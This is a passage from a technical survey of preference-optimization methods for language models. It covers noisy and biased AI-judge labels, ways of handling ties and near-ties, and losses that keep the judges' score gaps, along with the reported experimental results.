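RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, another method that corrects individual labels, withstood flipped labels much better than the other methods. Finding the flips can't fully explain this, because both also beat ordinary DPO on data without any added flips. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped pairs alike, yet it performed just as well.

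*PLC-DPO* (2026) better documents how well it detects flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the average estimated flip probability was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the others. The estimate also predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the original UltraFeedback labels, which happened on 22.9% of pairs. Such a disagreement could come from a label error or a difference in taste between two judges, and the estimate doesn't show which.

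All these methods work best when the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true one. When labels were flipped at random, the angle was about 22° for both DPO and RW-DPO, and RW-DPO mostly improved the estimate of the scale. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle was 34° for DPO and 32° for RW-DPO, compared with 9° for training on correct labels. A model that has learned the wrong preference from such labels will assign them a high probability, so it is unlikely to correct them.

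### Biased judges that fit the model

Label flips create a systematic bias when they are more common in one direction than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives pair weights for a noise model with a separate flip rate in each direction. Suppose a label flips 15% of the time when the first response is better and 5% of the time when the second is. Between two equally good responses, the first then wins only 45% of comparisons.

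A Bradley-Terry model can fit biased labels exactly. The judge that adds two points to B produces log-odds of −1, 7 and 6. Because −1 + 7 = 6, a model with scores of 9, 10 and 3 reproduces every win rate. With β = 2, DPO then gives B 61% and A 37%, although A is the better response. More labels from this judge would only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. By contrast, random flips at the same rate for every pair preserve the order of the responses as long as the rate is below one half.

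Consistency does not prevent bias either. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. But all eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and all were affected by emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new versions and may have changed more than the tone, so some of that drop may come from lost clarity. Models with better-calibrated probabilities were not less biased.

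The paper also compared ordinary AI judges from 2024 and 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, beyond the changes that repeating the prompt would cause, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026. Other biases remained, and the effect of padding reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five 2026 judges were biased against them, even when the padded answer was better. A fixed correction for a preference for long answers could therefore make the 2026 judges' labels worse.

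Adding a second judge may not help much, because largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the 2026 judges and the typed decision models (correlation 0.95).

### What swapping the order removes

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found much larger position effects. Three AI judges compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders and could also declare a tie. The last column gives the estimated odds that the judge would pick the second of two equally good summaries over the first.

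| Judge | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times | Odds for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 110 to 1 |

Both the models and the prompt differ from those that Lukassen and colleagues used. The judges here had to answer with a single letter, while the AI judges in that study wrote a short explanation first. Either difference could explain the contrast.

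Judging each pair in both orders separates position bias from preference, because swapping the responses changes which one the bias favors but not their quality. If the true log-odds of A over B are 1 and the second position adds 2 for whichever response is there, the measured log-odds of A over B are −1 when A comes first and 3 when it comes second, which average to the true value of 1.

Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities or many repeated verdicts. Most recipes have neither, and what they do instead affects the gaps:

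- Showing each pair once in random order averages the win rates, not the log-odds. A then beats B 61% of the time, and the three gaps become 0.45, 3.7 and 4.7. The order is right again, but the bias now acts as extra noise, which shrinks the smallest gap most.
- Keeping only pairs with the same winner in both orders doubles every gap, if the two verdicts are independent. A larger β can compensate for that. But this filter discards 71% of the comparisons between A and B and only 2% of those between A and C.

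For the typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from both orders removed the position bias and doubled the computation. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't remove biases that depend on the responses themselves. A longer response is still longer in second place, so averaging the two orders still counts the judge's preference for length as quality. Zhang and colleagues model only position, and suggest extending their method to length by treating it as an effect that changes sign when the order changes. But the length difference between the two responses is the same in both orders, so swapping alone can't identify its effect. Identifying it requires either responses rewritten to differ only in length or labels from a source without the bias.

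### Correcting a judge with human labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Their debiased version of DPO works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss on all the AI-labelled pairs.
2. Have the same AI judge label the pairs that people have labelled.
3. On those pairs, compute the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label. The average difference estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss.
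4. If a different model wrote the human-labelled responses, weight each pair by how much more likely the model behind the AI-labelled data was to write it.
5. Subtract the estimated distortion from the loss in step 1 and train on the result.

When the judge and the person agree, the difference in step 3 is zero. When they disagree, subtracting it pushes the policy towards the person's choice. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and the biased judge does so 27% of the time. If m is the gap in implicit rewards, the AI labels contribute a slope of σ(m) − 0.27 to the loss and the correction contributes 0.27 − 0.73. The total is σ(m) − 0.73, which is zero when the gap matches people's preferences. The correction works without identifying length as the cause of the error, but the human-labelled pairs have to include enough cases where length misled the judge.

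The guarantee bounds how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. With N AI labels, n human labels and a disagreement rate of ν, the bound has one term that scales with √(1/N) and another that scales with √(ν/n). If the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 human labels make the second term as small as 10,000 would if the two always disagreed. A third term covers errors in the weights from step 4. The result assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can express the human scores.

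Debiased IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. During training, it estimates a win rate by having the AI judge compare fresh responses from the policy with responses from the reference policy. It then measures the judge's errors on the human-labelled pairs, gives more weight to errors on responses that the current policy is likely to write, and subtracts the weighted errors from the estimate. Errors in the judge and in the assumed source of the human-labelled responses enter the leading bias term only as a product, so that term vanishes if either is correct. With far more AI labels than human ones, and under further conditions, no regular estimator of the win rate has a lower variance in large samples than this one.

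The weights are a practical weakness. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The algorithm caps the weights to limit the effect of such cases, but the theory assumes the cap never takes effect.

In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. The last row of the table shows a more realistic test, with Qwen3-1.7B as the weak judge and the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of the human. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

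| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the loss from random flips and about 60% of the loss from the weak judge. Only the last row tests the problem the method is meant to solve, because random flips aren't a bias in the sense used here. The comparison also leaves out DPO trained on only the correct 20% of the labels. By the formula for robust DPO, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped carries about 1/25 as much information as a correct one, so the correct labels may have supplied most of the useful information.

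Debiased IPO gained less in a similar test on summaries, with Qwen3-30B as the weaker judge and gpt-oss-20b as the stronger one. At a low sampling temperature, its win rate was 79.0%, compared with 77.6% for IPO on the mixed labels and 84.3% for IPO on all the stronger judge's labels. Giving the stronger judge's labels extra weight raised debiased IPO's win rate to 82.4%. At a higher temperature, debiased IPO did worse than ordinary offline IPO on the mixed labels, with win rates of 67.8% without the extra weight and 73.1% with it, compared with 74.6%.

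## Ties and near-ties

### Three reasons for a tie

Correcting a wrong label assumes that the pair has a right one. Some pairs don't, because neither response is better. A judge may call a tie or give two responses the same score for any of these reasons:

- Equal quality: the responses are equally good, and the true gap is zero.
- A limited judge: A is slightly better than B, but this judge can't tell.
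- A coarse scale: a judge that rates in whole numbers gives a 9 to both a response worth 8.6 and one worth 9.4. A noisy judge with finer scores would prefer the better one 69% of the time.

A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, that the judge missed the difference between them, or that the scale was too coarse to record it. The quality gap is zero only in the first case. In the other two, the tie indicates that the gap is small, and a more sensitive judge or a finer scale could still reveal it.

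*TODO* (Guo, Yin et al., 2024) gives an example from the binarised UltraFeedback data. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois both say she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both 8.5. One answer adds "Confidence: 95%", and the dataset marks that answer as chosen.

### Forcing a winner, dropping the pair or labelling it both ways

A developer who forces a choice between two tied responses records a preference that doesn't exist. If that pair appears only once in the data, DPO pushes the implicit rewards of the two responses apart without limit, as it does for any label treated as certain.

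When the model treats many tied pairs alike, what it learns from them depends on how the developer picked the winners. Random picks push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel. A rule that favours some feature, such as picking the longer response, teaches the model to favour it too.

Dropping a tied or nearly tied pair avoids inventing an order, but it removes the evidence that the gap between the two responses is small. The model then has to infer that gap from other comparisons, which mostly show large differences.

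The third option is to include the pair twice, once in each direction. If m is the gap between the implicit rewards, the loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 0. That is correct for equal quality and slightly wrong for a near-tie. If A and B, with true scores of 9 and 8, both end up at 8.5, the best policy for β = 2 and a uniform reference gives them 48% each instead of 60% and 37%. The average score falls only from 8.45 to 8.33.

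### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before DPO. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold α. The judge sees the true gap d plus logistic noise, picks a winner if the result is larger than α in either direction, and otherwise calls a tie. With ν = exp(α), this gives

P(i beats j) = σ(d − α)

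P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν · exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · exp(−d/2) · P(i beats j)

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both reduce to the Bradley-Terry model when ties are impossible (ν = 1 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson). The table uses ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson so that equally good responses tie half the time in both.

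| Comparison | Gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal responses | 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| A against B | 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| B against C | 5 | 98.0% / 1.8% / 0.2% | 85.4% / 14.0% / 0.6% |
| A against C | 6 | 99.3% / 0.7% / 0.1% | 90.7% / 9.0% / 0.2% |

Ties become rarer as the gap grows, so their frequency helps measure it. In the Rao-Kupper model, with gap d and threshold α, the log-odds of a win are d − α and the log-odds of a loss are −d − α. For A against B, these are −0.10 and −2.10. Half their difference gives d = 1, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives α = 1.10.

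Ties are informative even when the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If every pair must have a winner, responses A, B and C get the same labels whether their scores are 9, 8 and 3 or 9, 4 and 3. If the judge instead calls a tie whenever the gap is below 2 points, A and B tie in the first case, and B and C tie in the second. Each verdict then shows whether the gap is at least 2 points, but not its exact size.

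The two models disagree about the cost of dropping ties. In the Davidson model, the odds of a win against a loss are exp(d) with or without ties, so dropping them wastes data but leaves the gaps correct. In the Rao-Kupper model, dropping them exaggerates every gap. Tossing a coin for each tie has the opposite effect, as Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove. Their formula for the gap that a Bradley-Terry fit then recovers is

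d + log( (2ν + (1 + ν²) · exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν · exp(−d)) )

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most log((1 + ν²) / 2ν). For ν = 3 that limit is 0.51, and the gaps come out as follows:

| Comparison | True gap | Ties dropped | Ties decided by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| B against C | 5 | 6.08 | 4.50 |
| A against C | 6 | 7.09 | 5.49 |

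In proportion, both errors are largest for the smallest gap.

The Davidson model also describes the common practice of judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree. If the two verdicts are independent and position adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of whichever response it favours, the results follow the model exactly, with d equal to twice the judge's own gap and ν equal to (exp(b) + exp(−b)) / 2. Equally good responses then tie 50% of the time without position bias and 79% of the time with b = 2. A high rate of such ties can therefore come from position bias rather than from similar responses.

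### DPO-RK and DPO-D

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, from September 2024, Chen and colleagues build both models into DPO. The formula that expresses a reward through the policy comes from the penalised objective and doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. They can therefore set d equal to the gap in implicit rewards, as DPO does, and substitute it into either model. The loss is minus the log of the probability of whatever the judge reported. For DPO-RK, the Rao-Kupper version, this gives

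- for a win: −log σ(d − α)
- for a tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1)

For DPO-D, the Davidson version, it gives

- for a win: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν · exp(−d/2))
- for a tie: the same expression plus d/2 − log(2ν)

A win still pushes the two responses apart. A tie has no effect when the gap d is zero and otherwise pulls d back toward zero. At d = 1, this pull is about three times as strong in DPO-RK as in DPO-D, with the same values of ν as above.

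Both losses closely resemble labelling a tie both ways. DPO-RK is DPO with a margin of α, applied once to each clear pair and once in each direction to each tied pair. For DPO-D with ν = 1, the win probability simplifies to σ(d/2)² and the tie probability to 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). Up to a constant, the loss is then ordinary DPO with half the β, on data that contain each clear pair twice and each tied pair once in each direction, so a developer could get the same result without changing the loss function.

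### Tests on translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for DPO-RK and 1 for DPO-D, and tested both methods on three tasks. For translation from Chinese and from French into English, they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b to sample 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as the tied pair.

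The third task was to summarise Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. They first trained a model with DPO on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt as tied. This marked about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, as ties. To check this choice, they reversed the labels of all the tied pairs and trained with DPO again. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels of those pairs seem to have carried little useful information.

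The table shows each method's best score over the β values tried, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets. If runs tie for the best score, it shows the one with the lowest divergence. It leaves out one DPO run whose translations were three times as long as the reference translations.

| Task | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, ties given a winner | DPO-RK, with ties | DPO-D, with ties |
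|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, BLEURT | 67.1 (29) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (12) | 67.1 (13) |
| French–English, BLEURT | 76.5 (11) | 76.4 (9) | 76.6 (13) | 76.6 (10) |
| Summaries, win rate | 71.5% (57) | 69.5% (71) | 68.0% (12) | 71.5% (54) |

Adding ties with a forced winner lowered DPO's best score on all three tasks, though only slightly on French. The tie-aware methods did not meaningfully beat DPO trained on clear pairs, but they stayed closer to the reference policy at a similar score. On summaries, at a divergence of about 6, DPO trained on clear pairs won 59.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and DPO-RK won 65.6%.

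This advantage is uncertain. Each setting had one training run, and the win rates come from only 256 summaries. On Chinese, DPO with clear pairs scored best at the largest β tried, so a larger β might have narrowed the difference. The French results are also mixed. As β rose from 0.3 to 1.2, DPO-RK's translations grew to 1.57 times the length of the references and scored worse on two other quality measures, BLEU and COMET. Ordinary DPO with forced ties had the highest BLEU of any French run and matched the highest COMET score, at a divergence of only 8.5.

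Training on ties had its clearest effect on the implicit rewards. Chen and colleagues measured the gap in implicit reward within each of 3,980 held-out tied pairs of Chinese–English translations. With β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave these gaps a standard deviation of 13.2. Dropping the ties had removed the information that some translations are nearly equal, so the model strongly preferred one of the two, in no consistent direction. Adding ties with a forced winner reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and DPO-RK reduced it to 1.3.

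The forced labels reduced the gaps because the labels followed no pattern the model could learn. DPO hardly widened the gaps on the tied pairs during training. If the true win rate for these pairs is 50%, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two responses, so training on them keeps the policy near its starting point. It also limits learning on the clear pairs, whose gaps grew much less.

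A strong preference between two equally good responses need not lower the policy's average score, but it makes the policy's responses less varied and moves the policy further from the reference model than the scores justify.

### Other work on ties

Liu and colleagues used open-source language models to mark ties in an existing dataset. They report that fine-tuning with the Rao-Kupper model significantly outperformed fine-tuning with the Bradley-Terry model. For datasets without ties, they propose correcting for the shrinkage in estimated preference strength that would result from labeling tied pairs at random.

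Guo and colleagues used the same loss as DPO-RK but with a lower threshold, 0.5, at which two equally good responses have a 24% chance of tying. They trained on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and counted pairs with equal scores as ties. The table gives average accuracy on six standard benchmarks. Before preference training, the Mistral model scored 69.3% and the Llama model 71.1%.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
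|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

TODO did better than DPO in every row, but its largest lead came without ties, where the two differ only by the margin. Adding ties changed TODO's averages very little, except for the drop for Mistral at 30% ties. So most of the gain for Mistral can't come from information in the ties.

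On Chatbot Arena data, including human-marked ties in training raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%. On UltraFeedback, including pairs that GPT-4 had scored equally lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. The results may differ because people declare a tie after comparing the responses, whereas equal scores may only reflect a coarse scale. But differences this small could also be due to chance.

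Tie-aware losses have not become standard. Among the 2026 recipes described earlier, *FinTrace* drops ties, and *LLM-jp-4* and *CantoneseLLM v2* require a minimum gap. *Ministral 3* comes closest to using ties, because a calibrated probability of 50% has the same effect as labelling a pair both ways.

### The case for dropping close pairs

Dropping close pairs was already common in 2024. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers kept only pairs whose chosen response was marked "better" or "significantly better". Qwen2's developers paired the best response with the worst, which also leaves out most close pairs.

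The main argument for favoring pairs with larger score gaps is label noise. If one point of score is one unit of log-odds, a noisy judge mislabels 27% of pairs with a gap of 1, 12% with a gap of 2 and 5% with a gap of 3. A developer who can train on only a limited number of pairs therefore gets more reliable labels by choosing those with larger gaps.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared training on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the gap between the scores AI judges gave the two responses. Pairs with a gap of 1 gave the worst results on every measure. On one measure from SysBench, a test of following system instructions, the model trained on them scored 80.9%, compared with 82.9% for a gap of 2 and 83.2% for gaps of 3 or more, so increasing the gap from 1 to 2 helped more than increasing it further.

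*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that close pairs make poor training data, but that the widest gap is not the best. It chose responses by their position in each prompt's reward distribution. The best pair was usually the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean reward, which did better than the highest- and lowest-reward responses. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of only 34.6%, but no choice of pair made the model worse than it was before DPO.

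*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that DPO converges faster when two responses differ widely, and in a consistent direction, in both reward and probability under the current policy.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps in DPO's implicit rewards. A small implicit gap means that the model has not yet learned to separate the responses, so the pair gets a larger weight in training. This method is compatible with selecting pairs with large gaps in the judge's scores, because a developer can choose pairs that meet both criteria.

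In the experiments on judge scores and rewards, every close pair was labelled with a winner. The results show that close pairs are poor examples of better and worse responses, which fits the drop in DPO's scores that Chen and colleagues saw. The experiments didn't test whether the same pairs would help if the developer labelled them as ties.

### Margins that depend on distance

*Mind the Gap* approaches near-ties through the text of the responses instead of the verdict. Its starting point is that a network may be barely able to separate two nearly identical texts. The DPO loss at a gap of zero is then almost as low as it can get, although the model has learned no order. Requiring a fixed margin would fix this, but it would also demand a large gap between responses that mean the same thing. The proposed method, SA-DPO, scales the margin by the distance between the responses:

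−log σ(m − τ · Δ(y, y′))

Here m is again the gap in implicit rewards, τ is a constant, and Δ measures the distance between the two responses, for example as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning).

SA-DPO requires a smaller gap between similar responses than a fixed margin would, but never a smaller one than DPO. At a distance of zero, its loss is plain DPO, which still widens the gap, and at any other distance it requires a wider gap than DPO does. Unlike the loss for a tie, it never pulls two responses together.

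The paper's near-synonym test used 100 pairs of responses with almost the same wording. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a gap of about 6.3. The paper counts SA-DPO's result as a success because training converged. But if the responses in each pair are equivalent, the gap should be zero, and SA-DPO ended further from zero than DPO did.

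The results on ordinary data are better. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured how often the learned scores agreed with the labels on test pairs. SimPO, the fixed-margin method in the comparison, also drops the reference policy. SimPO and SA-DPO had the same average margin.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distant half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
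| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another dataset, SA-DPO led DPO by about two points on both halves. Its answers to 200 prompts beat DPO's 58.5% of the time, according to a reward model.

The last row of the table also shows that similarly worded responses can differ in quality. If the most ambiguous pairs were true ties with random labels, no method could agree with the labels much more than half the time, yet SA-DPO reached 70%. Two solutions to a maths problem, for example, can differ by a single digit that makes one of them wrong. Conversely, Liu and colleagues cite two answers about *Oliver Twist* that share little wording but have an average score gap of zero across ten reward models. Developers therefore need the judge's scores or a tie verdict to tell whether two responses are tied, because the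 distance between the texts is not a reliable guide.

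## Methods that keep the score, and when they help

When a recipe labels pairs by comparing scores, the score gap is still available when training begins, and keeping it takes only one stored number per pair. Below, g is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and m is again the gap in implicit rewards.

### Losses that use the gap

The most direct method ignores the label and fits the gap. Fisch and colleagues call it distilled DPO, and its loss on a pair is

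(m − g)²

The CDPO loss of Whitfill and Slocum has the same form. Its minimum is at m = g, so every pair has its own finite target. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both m and g and leaves the loss unchanged, so the method works on any pair a reward model can score, labelled or not. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the data cover every possible pair of responses, minimising this loss gives the best penalised policy for those scores. The scores must be finite, but the judge's verdicts don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

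Viano and colleagues keep the label and add the rating to it. They start from the usual penalised objective, but the reward is now r + (β/β₁) · r̂, where r is the unknown reward behind the labels and r̂ is the rating. The algebra behind DPO then gives the loss of their first method, RDPO:

−log σ( m − (β/β₁) · g )

RDPO is DPO with a margin proportional to the score gap, and a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while RDPO with β₁ = β gives A over B a weight of 0.73 and A over C a weight of 0.998. But the loss never rises as m grows past the margin, so a label with no uncertainty still pushes the two responses apart without limit. A variant, RIPO, uses a squared loss, (m − (β/β₁) · g − 1/2)², which gives m a finite target.

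Their third method, ML-RDPO, treats the label and the rating gap as two separate measurements of the true gap. The label follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the rating gap equals the true gap plus normal noise with variance V. Maximising the joint likelihood gives

−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

which is the DPO loss plus a weighted distilled DPO loss. If some pairs have no ratings, they contribute only the first term. RDPO needs a gap for every pair, so a developer would first have to estimate the missing ones.

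The next table treats A over B and A over C as two isolated pairs whose labels are certain, with β₁ = β and V = 1. The DPO and RDPO losses have no minimum at a finite gap, so for those two methods the table shows the gap at which the loss on each pair has fallen to 0.31.

| Method | A against B (true gap 1) | A against C (true gap 6) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, stopped | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distilled DPO | 1 | 6 |
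| RDPO, stopped | 2 | 7 |
| RIPO | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| ML-RDPO | 1.23 | 6.00 |

When trained on all three pairs, distilled DPO reaches the best policy whether the scores are 9, 8 and 3 or 9, 4 and 3, even though both sets of scores produce the same labels.

RDPO can count the same information twice. Suppose the labels come from a noisy judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. The labels and the margin then each add g to the fitted gap, so with β₁ = β the minimum is at m = 2g. With β = 2, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%, which is the best policy for β = 1, instead of 60%, 37% and 3%. For other values of β₁, the effective coefficient is ββ₁/(β + β₁). RDPO therefore has a weaker penalty than DPO when the two are compared at the same β.

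The methods also differ on ties. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung et al., 2024) reports that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. For these pairs, distilled DPO pulls the implicit rewards together, while RDPO reduces to plain DPO and pushes them apart, in favor of whichever response the recipe happened to label as preferred. RIPO sets a gap of 1/2, and ML-RDPO with V = 1 settles at a gap of 0.4.

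None of these losses restores the level, because they use only the difference between two scores. Viano and colleagues leave open how to use the individual ratings as well. The developer also has to choose a unit for the scores. On a ten-point scale with β = 0.1, distilled DPO trains the model to multiply the odds of A against B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when their scores differ by 1. Dividing all the scores by ten has the same effect as raising β to 1.

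### Training on several responses at once

If the recipe keeps only A and C, distilled DPO learns that they are 6 points apart and learns nothing about B. Listwise training uses all the responses to a prompt in one loss. In the version by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, the model's implicit rewards m₁, m₂, … define a distribution over the sampled responses,

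P(i) = exp(m_i) / sum over j of exp(m_j)

and the loss is the cross-entropy between a target distribution p and this one:

−sum over i of p_i · log P(i)

With two responses and a target of 100% for the chosen one, this is the DPO loss. A graded target restores the gaps between the scores. If the target is proportional to the exponentiated scores, A, B and C get 73%, 27% and 0.2%, and the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 above B's and B's is 5 above C's. Small errors in a bad response's score have little effect, since rating C a 4 instead of a 3 raises its target only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

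Sun and colleagues build a separate target for each criterion in the ratings, such as helpfulness or honesty, and train on weighted mixtures of these targets. They compared the method with DPO on six benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | DPO | Listwise with mixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B Instruct | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B Chat | 36.8% | 40.0% |
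| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 60.5% | 61.5% |

Putting all the weight on either helpfulness or honesty gave an average of 45.6%. Those scores are in the range of the 1B Llama model, so most of the gain there probably came from the list and not from mixing criteria. But a list also contains more responses than a pair, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the graded target from that of the extra text. These benchmarks also don't measure whether people prefer the answers.

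### What the theory guarantees

Viano and colleagues start from a known guarantee for DPO. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy falls short of the best penalised reward by at most a constant times

√( C · R² · e^(4R) · log(|Π| / δ) / N )

Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and C measures how well the data cover the responses that those policies would write. The factor e^(4R) makes the bound grow rapidly with R. Keeping the bound constant while R rises from 1 to 6 would take more than 17 billion times as many pairs. This factor arises because upsets are rare, which is also why large gaps take so many pairs to measure.

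An accurate rating measures a large gap as easily as a small one. Let E be the rating error, the average squared difference between the rated gap and the true gap. For RDPO, with a suitable β₁, the bound becomes

√( C · min{ DPO's error term, E } )

where DPO's error term is everything under the first square root except C. If the ratings are accurate, E is the smaller of the two and the reward range drops out. The benefit shrinks as E grows, and once E exceeds DPO's term, only DPO's guarantee is left. The suitable β₁ is β times E divided by DPO's term, so a developer who wanted to set it this way would need to know the rating error in advance.

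For ML-RDPO, R² + V replaces the exponential factor. With V = 1, raising R from 1 to 6 requires about 18 times as many pairs. This result assumes the rating errors average out to zero, so that more data helps. RDPO allows biased ratings, but more data doesn't reduce E.

These theorems give upper bounds, so RDPO's smaller bound doesn't prove that DPO needs exponentially more data. A better proof might lower DPO's bound too. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable for methods that learn from a fixed set of rankings.

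The assumptions also fit synthetic data poorly. The theory treats each label as a random draw that depends on the true scores, and ML-RDPO assumes that errors in the label and the rating are independent. In the binarised UltraFeedback data, the label is usually the sign of the rating gap. If GPT-4 overrated a response badly enough to reverse a pair, the label is wrong as well, so relying on the labels instead of the ratings gives little protection.

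### Tests on three models

Viano and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the binarised UltraFeedback data and measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. The comparison included methods that use only rankings (DPO, IPO and SimPO), one that uses only ratings (distilled DPO), and two others that use both. Nvidia had used one of those two, RPO, to train Nemotron-4 340B. RPO converts the rating gap g into a win rate, σ(g), and trains the model to match it.

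In all six tests, the top method used both rankings and ratings. RDPO had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO came first for Zephyr and Mistral, and RPO came first for Llama.

They chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on Zephyr, with these win rates on AlpacaEval (standard errors are mostly between 1.1 and 1.5 points):

| RDPO, β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, V | Win rate |
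|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Zephyr scored 15.1% before preference training, so the best settings added about eight points. With little trust in the ratings (the top row), both methods made the model worse. These settings are the closest to plain DPO, with the same β (0.1) and learning rate as the DPO baseline. That baseline may therefore have been poorly tuned for Zephyr, in which case part of the lead comes from the search over β₁ and V.

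ML-RDPO's lead over distilled DPO is also hard to interpret. At V = 1/100, the ML-RDPO loss on a pair reaches its minimum within 0.01 of the rating gap, so the two methods have almost the same target. But Viano and colleagues trained distilled DPO at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, because they say it needed the lower rate to work well.

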